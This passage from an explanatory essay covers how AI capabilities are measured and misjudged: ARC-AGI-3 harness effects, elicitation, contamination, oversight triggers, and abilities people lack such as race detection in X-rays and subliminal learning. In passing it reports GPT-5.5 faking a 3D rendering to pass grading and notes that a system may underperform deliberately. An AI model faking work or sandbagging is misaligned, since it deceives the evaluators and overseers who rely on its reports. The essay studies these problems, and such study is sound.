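ADeLe's scores don't depend on how other models did, but Zhou and colleagues set the levels of its scales by how few people can answer a question. Starting from statistics on education, they adopted a rule of thumb that nearly anyone can answer a question at level 1, about one person in ten at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. They haven't yet checked these proportions on real samples of people.

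This rule stops making sense not far above the levels now in use. At level 11, only one person in ten billion could answer, and there aren't that many people. Levels that high would need a different definition, although Zhou and colleagues describe the scales as having no upper limit. A more immediate problem is that the current version's rubrics stop at "5 or above" and it has very few good questions that hard. The best models in the study already had some ability scores above 5, which the researchers got by extending the curve. To fit the curves, they assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this assumption half the total weight. If a model answered everything correctly up to level 5, its score would depend almost entirely on that assumption.

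An unfamiliar system might also find different tasks difficult than people do. Very few people can multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, so the task would get a high level, but a calculator does it reliably and can't understand a nursery rhyme. ADeLe offers a way to notice such a mismatch. If a system's success rate doesn't fall as the demand rises, the scale poorly describes what that system finds hard. For the language models, success fell with demand on 17 of the 18 scales when the researchers looked only at questions where that demand was the highest. The exception was spatial reasoning, which they attributed to having too few suitable questions. A tester would need to look at the success rates themselves, because the fitted curve always slopes downwards.

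The list of abilities has a human bias too. Zhou and colleagues drew on research into animals and AI as well as people, but they write in their supplement that each general ability reflects "a core human cognitive ability". They expect to add more abilities, provided that people can understand them. This condition would exclude an ability that nobody could describe, but not echolocation, which people understand well enough to write a rubric for even though they cannot do it.

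Item response theory and factor analysis don't need a description, so they could in principle reveal a group of questions that some systems answer well for reasons nobody understands. But somebody still has to put those questions in the test. Zhou and colleagues chose questions in English with answers that a grader could check, then removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two AI graders couldn't agree with confidence on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. This made the data cleaner, but it also made the test less likely to include questions that allow a strange but valid answer.

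As with other tests, the scores also depend on the set-up. Zhou and colleagues ran o1 on its "low" reasoning-effort setting. They let the reasoning models write up to 16,384 tokens per answer and the others up to 2,000. A higher effort setting might have raised o1's ability score on the same questions.

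## How the test set-up hides or exaggerates ability

Before testing o1, Zhou and colleagues set it to low effort. Every tester makes similar choices about how long a model may think, what it can remember, which tools it has and how much the test may cost. In 2026 several groups ran the same models on the ARC-AGI-3 games in different harnesses, and the scores differed so much that the results are a natural experiment in how the harness affects scores.

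These games come without instructions. Anyone can play or study the 25 in the public set, while the official scores of leading models come from the 55 in the semi-private set. ARC Prize calls that set semi-private because testing a model can mean sending the games to an outside company's servers, so some could leak even though the companies agree not to keep them. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, so scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable.

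### What the standard harness discarded

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which seemed odd for a model that had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. GPT-5.5 had done even worse, at 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to see how the models had played, which prompted OpenAI to look at Sol's attempts. At first, the model didn't seem very bright to OpenAI's researchers, since it spent a long time on each action and made little progress. Then they found two causes of the poor performance in ARC Prize's standard harness.

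Leading models write private reasoning before they act, and the standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and the brief notes accompanying them, but not to the plans and insights behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol lost access to its early moves as well.

A chess player in this situation would find a five-move combination, play the first move and then forget the other four. The player would still have the board and the list of moves, but would have to work out the combination again on every turn.

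OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available throughout a task. If a conversation gets too long, a summary replaces it. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex work the same way. Training like this puts little pressure on a model to learn to copy everything important into its visible notes, so losing its earlier reasoning probably hurts its performance more than it would for a model trained without that reasoning.

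OpenAI then tested Sol on the public games with two settings changed. One retained the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol produced about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move. Both settings were changed together, so the results don't show how much each one helped.

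Scores on the public and semi-private games are easy to mix up. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones.

### Astra in two harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran the comparison itself on the semi-private games, using two harnesses. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

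| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best result from each harness, but those results came from different effort levels. When both harnesses were run at maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

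ARC Prize used a single run at each setting, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. But chance can't plausibly explain why Astra scored at least 35 points higher with the adapter at all six levels.

The most surprising result is in the bottom row. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than its best score in the standard harness. If that setting switches private reasoning off, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps from how it kept the rest of the record. Restoring Astra's earlier thoughts may therefore be only part of the explanation. Running the games with only one of the two features switched on would help to settle this.

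In the standard harness, Astra depended on its notes and invented a kind of algebraic shorthand for them. A single line could record which parts of a mechanism to extend, retract or shorten, and in what order. The standard harness therefore tests a model's ability to take good notes as well as its ability to learn a game.

A spending limit can also affect a score. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs exceeded that cap. The cheapest run used the adapter and cost about $17,000, while the most expensive used the standard harness and cost about $50,000. If ARC Prize had stopped the runs at $10,000, the unfinished levels would have scored zero and Astra would have looked much weaker.

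TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. In that harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, or about 55 points. Switching Astra to the adapter at maximum effort added another 36 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new model, but someone who saw only the highest and lowest scores would attribute all of it to the model.

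### Revealing an ability or supplying one

ARC Prize says the standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. OpenAI argues that no benchmark measures a model in isolation, so testers should use the settings that best match how people use the model.

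ARC Prize had good reason to be suspicious of harnesses. When it launched the benchmark, it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had built a system around it. The Decoder reported that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The harness's built-in strategies didn't carry over, so it had supplied much of the ability on the familiar game.

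The Provider Adapter is different, because it contains nothing about the games and the gain appeared on games that weren't public. Chollet made much the same distinction in a response to OpenAI quoted by The Decoder. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, but accepted general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", but thought this was acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

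Using one harness for everyone doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. If the harness deletes something that one developer's models rely on and another's don't, the test is harder for the first developer's models. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and AI systems the same way as far as possible, but its human players could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, which a model can't do if the harness deletes its reasoning between moves.

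The adapter seems mostly to reveal an ability that Astra already had. Working out a game's rules is a separate ability from deciding what to remember, so treating the loss of memory as a failure to learn would be a case of auxiliary oversight. Deciding what to remember may also be part of intelligence, and a test of note-taking could fairly give a lower score to a model that takes poor notes. The 99.9% result is for Astra with OpenAI's memory features, so a company that used the model without them shouldn't expect the same result.

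Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger jump. It says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the harness from Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, compared with 30.16% without it. The 30.16% is the official score in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so it comes from the 55 semi-private games. Strands ran 25 games and doesn't name the set, but the public set has exactly 25 and outsiders don't have access to the other sets, so the two scores almost certainly come from different games.

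The conditions differed in more than memory. With the Strands harness, Opus 5 could search a complete log of each game and write and run its own scripts. It wrote 734 of them across the 25 games.

The change of games probably doesn't explain much of a 70-point gain, since ARC Prize considers the public games harder. Tuning is a more serious concern, because the public games had been available for months and developers could have adjusted a harness until it worked on them. Running the Strands harness on the semi-private games would test this. ARC Prize verifies an outside result only if the scores on the two sets are within 15 points of each other, so Opus 5 would need about 85% on the semi-private games.

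ARC Prize had tried Astra in PRO-LONG, the research harness that Strands built on. In a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. This is right when comparing Astra with people, but Astra should still get credit for writing the programs, as a person would.

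### What elicitation has gained elsewhere

Researchers have known for years that a small change to a prompt can greatly improve a model's performance. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to the arithmetic problems they gave a version of GPT-3. The same model's accuracy on one set of problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues compared improvements that developers can make after the main training, such as better prompts, tools and extra training on particular tasks. For each one, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. For most, it was more than five times as much, and for some, more than twenty times. The improvements typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Current models reason step by step without being told to, so Kojima's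 phrase adds little now, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show that memory can still make a large difference.

It is often hard to tell whether a higher score comes from better elicitation or a better model. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the work. When the benchmark came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

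According to The Decoder, the testers tried to get the newer models' best performance by giving them more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours of computing time for each project, and by having a second AI agent criticise the work as a demanding client would. But the better models and the better set-up were introduced together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the rise.

Sometimes elicitation improves performance very little. Epoch AI tested three models on the game Earthborne Rangers, in which an expert can achieve about 20 of the 21 objectives. The models played ten times and took their own notes, but seemed to learn little from them. The researchers then gave the models all the advice one experienced player could think of, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, and left all three far below the expert.

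A strategy guide nearly supplies the ability being tested, so the scores that stayed low even with one are better evidence of a real weakness than Sol's 7.8%. They aren't conclusive, because a different kind of help might have worked better. A system may also underperform deliberately, in which case better prompts and tools might not reveal its real ability.

### Scores that are too high

A model can get a high score because its training data included the test questions, or very similar ones. This is called contamination. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses the example of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because contamination had raised their scores on the originals.

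Developers don't have to cheat for this to happen. Public test questions end up in training data by accident. Even without a leak, researchers tend to keep methods that raise the score on a popular benchmark, so over time their methods become specially suited to that test.

The choice of questions can also make a model look more capable than it is. AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. You can't infer from a good AIME score how well a model handles similar problems with larger and more awkward numbers.

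Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with the help of 29 experts. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model gets 80% on a test of 200 questions and another gets 84%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, so the four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

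The exact percentages in the review deserve some caution because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately well. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

Some of the faults can lower scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which can make a model fail a question it could otherwise answer. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the ability to follow the format separately and allowing retries.

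Another check is to compare benchmarks with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several tests all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together, and be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. Astra's results seem not to fit this pattern. Its ARC-AGI-3 score in the standard harness was eight times Sol's, but it scored 61 on an intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, according to TNW. One pair of models can't show which test is at fault, and the two tests may measure different abilities.

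TNW also reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement of Astra after publishing it. The model's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offers a more innocent explanation: scores often shift just before a launch because the model, harness and grading are all still changing. He would like companies to say what changed whenever they revise a figure.

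Even an honest developer will exaggerate slightly by reporting the best of several runs. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of six runs will be about 2.5 points too high on average. This error is far smaller than the harness's effect on Astra's score, but it could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

Careless grading can exaggerate a system's ability. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a 3D model, and graders could detect this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. A grader who looked only at the finished image would have given GPT-5.5 too much credit.

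Outside reviews of benchmarks can help, but they depend on what the makers disclose. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI had recently examined eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because their makers hadn't published enough information.

### Benchmarks against real work

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, from October. Six models tried 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and the researchers graded the work by the standards they would apply to an employee. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The researchers would accept automating a task only if a model met every criterion.

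The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that needed judgement. When asked to design a graphic, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. In another task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which is the same kind of mistake as treating Sol's low score as a lack of ability.

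In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The six included the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

This is good evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't mean a model can take over a job. But the standard is strict. If a task had 20 criteria and a model met each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 in only 36% of attempts.

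The choice of tasks also affects the result. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If researchers keep removing tasks that models can do, the models will always fail the rest. Epoch's tasks also come from a single research organisation, so the results may not apply to other kinds of office work.

Other tests of open-ended work have had similar results. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, Buntz (2026) mentions a study that gave AI agents six days and $3,000 to do research. They could review the literature, write code and run experiments, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers recommended rejecting their papers.

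### Which error to expect

A tester can look for both errors by changing one thing at a time. If the score on the same tasks rises sharply in a new set-up that gives no hints about them, the old score was too low. Astra's result with the Provider Adapter fits this description. If the score falls on new tasks of equal difficulty in the same set-up, the old score made the ability look more general than it was. Opus 4.6, for example, did badly on an unfamiliar game in the Duke test. The Strands comparison changed both the games and the set-up, so it can't show how much each mattered.

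On this evidence, a score is most likely to be too low when the test takes away something the system relies on in normal use, such as its memory. This is the most worrying error for anyone who wants to know whether a system could do something dangerous, because one set-up in which it succeeds is enough to show that it could. It is also the most worrying error for a law that takes effect above a certain score, because a system that scores too low may not be covered.

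A score is more likely to be too high when developers could practise on the questions, or when someone uses short tasks with checkable answers to predict performance on long, open-ended work. An employer should worry more about a score that is too high than one that is too low, because a model that succeeds once under ideal conditions may still need constant supervision.

We can both underestimate and overestimate the same model. Astra's 62.7% understated how well it could learn an unfamiliar game, but anyone who took its 99.9% as a sign that it could do a researcher's job would have overestimated it.

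## Abilities that no human test looks for

A better harness can raise a score, but it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. Profiles based on human abilities are especially likely to miss abilities that people lack, because psychologists identify human abilities through factor analysis, which works only if some people reliably do better than others. If psychologists asked people to point to magnetic north without a compass or landmarks, the scores would probably vary only by luck and wouldn't correlate with anything. The analysis would find no ability, and the psychologists would drop the test.

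Researchers can add an ability to the list only after they notice it in another species or a machine. They often notice one when an animal or machine does something it has no obvious means of doing. In the 1790s the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani found that bats he had blinded could still avoid obstacles. More than a century passed before anyone detected the ultrasonic calls that guide them.

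### Race in X-rays

Some AI models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays were more likely to miss it in Black patients than in White ones. The models received only the X-ray, and radiologists generally believed that an X-ray doesn't show a patient's race. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues tried to explain how this could happen in *Reading Race* (2021), and the final results appeared in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022).

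The researchers trained standard image-recognition models on scans labelled with patients' self-reported race, then tested the models on new patients, including some at other hospitals. They scored the predictions with AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

The obvious explanations didn't account for the models' ability to predict race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with a score of 0.55, a patient's diagnoses reached 0.61 at best, and age, sex, disease and build combined reached only 0.65. Dimming the brightest parts of the image, which removes information about bone density, left the models' score at about 0.95. The models also did well on X-rays filtered until only fine texture remained, which the radiologists on the team couldn't recognise as X-rays.

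The comparison with radiologists is weaker than it sounds. Gichoya and colleagues describe radiologists' inability to see race as a "widely held, but tacit, belief", and radiologists don't normally train on thousands of examples labelled by race. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) suggests that people could learn some of the task. It used generated images to exaggerate the features that made a classifier more or less likely to label a patient Black. A panel of people could then describe several differences, including more conspicuous bones and collarbones that sat lower relative to the top of the lungs.

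Later work has also made the ability look less mysterious. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews evidence that a model can predict race just from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, and that the angle of the X-ray contributes a lot. In *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an AI system compared the X-rays that a race classifier most confidently labelled White with those it most confidently labelled Asian. The system mostly found differences in medical procedure, such as where a tube ended, and not in anatomy. The classifier was right only about 75% of the time, though, so stronger models may use other cues.

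Studies of other kinds of scan support the same conclusion. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race predictions from heart ultrasound were less accurate than predictions of age and sex, and didn't carry over well between institutions. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that classifiers for heart MRI relied mostly on areas outside the heart, including fat under the skin and flaws in the image.

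So the models may partly be recognising how hospitals treat and photograph different patients. Gichoya and colleagues had argued against this because their models worked at new hospitals, and when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of machine. These results rule out the quirks of a single hospital, but not practices that many hospitals share. However, no single practice seems to explain much. In the data behind the generated images, the X-ray beam passed from front to back in 76% of X-rays of White patients and 69% of those of Black patients, so a guess based only on the beam's direction would score about 0.54.

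A model that can recognise race may not do so when it makes a diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues took a model trained to detect disease and retrained only its last layer to predict race. It scored 0.86 for Black patients, so the other layers already contained information about race, although the model had not been trained to learn it. When Sutariya and Petersen tried something similar with a more careful training method, the score was only 0.64. They also cite work in which diagnostic models contained about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs, so learning to diagnose may have added little of that information.

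### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In a famous case, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers saw such mistakes as a sign that networks had learned meaningless noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether the invisible changes contained useful information.

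Suppose you alter a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until a network calls it a cat. You label it "cat" and do the same with thousands of other pictures. To a person, the collection looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on collections like this, then tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
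|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most convincing, because a network that learned from the visible contents of those pictures would learn the wrong answers. If every dog were labelled "cat", for example, a network that learned from ears and tails would call real dogs cats. The networks still got 43.7% right, so the invisible patterns must contain some information about real cats.

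Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon". We call the patterns meaningless because we can't see them, but training a network only for accuracy doesn't favour visible features, such as ears, over these patterns. The results also help to explain why an alteration designed to fool one network often fools others, since different networks learn similar patterns from the same kind of data.

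Li, Wang and colleagues disagree in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They thought a truly useful feature should help a network however it learns, so they also tried three training methods that don't use labels, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. They then measured how much of their full-picture performance networks kept when given only the visible or only the invisible features. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, networks kept 79% with the visible features but only 31% with the invisible ones. They call the invisible features shortcuts that suit one method of training.

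Their test may be slightly unfair to the invisible features, because those features came from networks that had learned from labels. But the visible features came from such networks too, and they transferred well. The result is therefore good evidence that the invisible features are less broadly useful, though it doesn't contradict the finding that they predict real labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) favours superposition as a different explanation of why networks are so easy to fool. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has room to keep separate, so they interfere with one another.

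In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner adds artefacts as a third category alongside signal and noise. An artefact is produced by the method of observation but can still help with prediction. For example, a lens flare shows where the sun was when someone took a photograph, even though there was no flare in the sky. Some patterns that people can't see may be artefacts like this. Others may be more like the colours in a bird's plumage that look dull to us but vivid to birds, which have an extra type of colour receptor. We can't tell which kind a pattern is from our failure to see it.

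The ability to use such a pattern helps a network label ordinary photographs, but it also lets an attacker put a few stickers on a stop sign and make a car's software classify it as a yield sign.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues describe an odder effect. They told a language model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

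No one could have found this by reading the lists of numbers, which contained nothing about owls. Cloud and colleagues also asked AI models to detect the hidden trait, and the models failed. The researchers found the effect only because they asked the student about something unrelated to its training. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers seem to carry traces of how one particular network works, and probably not a message that any intelligent reader could decode.

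*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two follow-up studies that looked for those traces. One suggested that making a model more likely to produce "owl" also makes it slightly more likely to produce certain unrelated numbers, because the network can't fully separate the word from the numbers. The other found that the trait passes through the few places in a list where the teacher would choose a different digit from the student. The effect vanished when the researchers left those digits out of the training.

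Nief and colleagues showed that the effect is fragile. LoRA, a low-compute way of training a model further, leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose rank limits how complex its changes can be. In their experiments with small open models, the effect was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the opening instructions. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with a baseline of 9%.

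The researchers traced much of the effect to a single word, "Qwen", which the usual instructions give as the model's name. When they switched the add-on off at that word and left it on everywhere else, the preference nearly disappeared.

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, which fits their results for small open models. LoRA may not explain the original results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers. Either way, subliminal learning hardly counts as an ability of the student, because the student doesn't use the numbers to achieve anything and picks up the preference as a side effect of learning to imitate them.

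### What AlphaZero could teach

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became far stronger than any person. It might therefore have learned things about chess that people don't know. Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues describe their search for such knowledge in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

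Researchers studying AlphaZero began with positions in which it had considered a good plan and a clearly worse one. They searched its internal activity for patterns that were consistently stronger for the good plans and treated each one as a possible concept, without having to name the concept beforehand.

Most patterns of this kind could be useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. They showed a weaker version of AlphaZero positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version learned to choose better moves in other positions of the same type. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and kept the concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than the human ones.

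Four top grandmasters then tried some of the positions as puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to further examples, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones. Four players is a tiny sample, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual puzzles. But the earlier test on the weaker network doesn't have that problem, and it shows that the positions contained something a learner could use elsewhere.

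If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, those concepts were unfamiliar but not beyond human understanding. Davidson's argument allows for this kind of case, because the players already shared the rules and the goal with AlphaZero. People would find it much harder to learn a concept from a system whose goal they didn't know.

GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which is a smaller example of something unfamiliar that people could work out. One line read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", and another note matched each control with its position on the screen. ARC Prize has seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and compact. The notation was new, but inventing shorthand is a familiar human ability, and anyone with the replay could check what the symbols referred to. The score depends only on which levels a model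 completes and how many actions it takes, so ARC Prize had to read the replays to notice the shorthand.

### Looking inside

Schut and colleagues found their concepts by examining the network's internal activity. This approach, called interpretability, can show how a system gets an answer even when different methods would produce the same behaviour.

A well-known example is the small network mentioned earlier, whose memorised answers interfered with a general method. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues worked out what that method was in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network had learned addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2.

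Nobody had told the network about clocks, but it had learned to treat numbers as angles:

1. **It turns each number into an angle** and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 would be 270° and 5 would be 150°.
2. **It combines the two angles** using rules from trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here, that gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. A similar rule for sines gives 0.87. Together, these identify an angle of 60°.
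3. **It compares the result with every possible answer** and gives the highest score to the one whose angle matches. On the twelve-hour clock, 60° is 2.

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring answers are only about 3° apart and would get almost the same score. The network therefore does the calculation on several clocks that run at different speeds and adds up the scores, since only the correct answer matches on all of them.

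Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network's internal representation of the numbers rose and fell in regular waves. They then tested whether the waves mattered by removing them. Removing the few important ones ruined the network's answers, while removing the rest did no harm. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses those waves than the pattern alone would be.

No child learns to add this way, but the method works for any two numbers on the clock, so rejecting it for being strange would be mechanistic chauvinism. However, the task itself was familiar, and the researchers knew that the network could add before they looked inside. Millière and Rathkopf also cite work showing that such a network can run several methods at once, even for this simple task.

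Researchers have found related methods in much larger models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark report that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, like a clock face stretched into a spring, and rotate it to add. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the answer, while another worked out that it ended in 5. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, as people do at school. A tester who relied on that description would have missed the unfamiliar method.

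In that study, the researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In December 2026, Anthropic said that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

Translating a model's activity into text may be least reliable for the abilities that are hardest to find in other ways, because a translator can use only words that people already have. If a model had a chess concept with no name, the translation might be a vague phrase such as "a good position", or the name of a similar human concept, which would make the model seem more ordinary than it was. A tester could check a translation by using it to predict what the model will do next.

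Another common technique is to train a simple program to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. Banerjee and colleagues did this when they retrained the last layer of their diagnostic model. It worked well, but only because they already suspected the model could recognise race. The search for AlphaZero's concepts is more promising for finding abilities that no one suspects, because the researchers needed only a way to tell good plans from bad ones. Judging plans would be much harder for a model that writes essays or runs a company.

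### Intelligence or sensitivity?

A system can detect things that most people can't without being intelligent, as a barometer does with changes in air pressure. If intelligence is an ability to reach goals or learn skills across varied situations, the race classifiers and the networks that used patterns invisible to people don't show much of it. Each had one task and became very sensitive to whatever helped with it. AlphaZero's concepts are closer to intelligence because AlphaZero uses them to plan in positions it has never seen, but it can use them only in chess.

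To find out whether an unfamiliar pattern is real or an artefact, Buckner suggests tracing what produces it, looking for it with very different methods, or seeing whether acting on it changes anything in the world. Li and colleagues later used the second approach, and their results are evidence that many of the patterns humans cannot see are not real. Even when a pattern is real, detecting it may show only that a system is sensitive to it, as a barometer is to air pressure.

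To find evidence of intelligence, a tester would have to set a new goal and see whether the system used its ability to reach it. Suppose an AI agent could recognise individual patients from their X-rays but had not been trained to use this ability for anything else. The tester could ask it to find X-rays that a hospital had filed under the wrong name, without mentioning that the images might help. If the agent thought of comparing them, checked its guesses against other records and stopped relying on the comparison when a new scanner made it unreliable, it would be making intelligent use of an ability that people lack. If it could only produce a matching score when someone asked for one, it would be more like a measuring instrument.

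## How oversight depends on recognising capability

Nobody could run an experiment like that for every ability an AI system might have, so governments and companies rely on triggers, which are things they can measure or declare that bring a duty into effect. Some triggers are capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a law, contract or company policy requires safeguards or changes someone's rights. Others use a proxy for ability that is easier to measure.

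| Trigger | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of operations used in training | In the EU, duties to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. In California, duties to publish safety information and report incidents |
| Named dangerous abilities | Tests of skills such as hacking | Stronger safeguards, or a delay to training or release |
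| Broad capability | Benchmarks, autonomy, number of users and other indicators | The same EU duties as for training compute |
| AGI in a contract | One party's declaration, later subject to expert verification | A change in commercial rights |

### Counting operations

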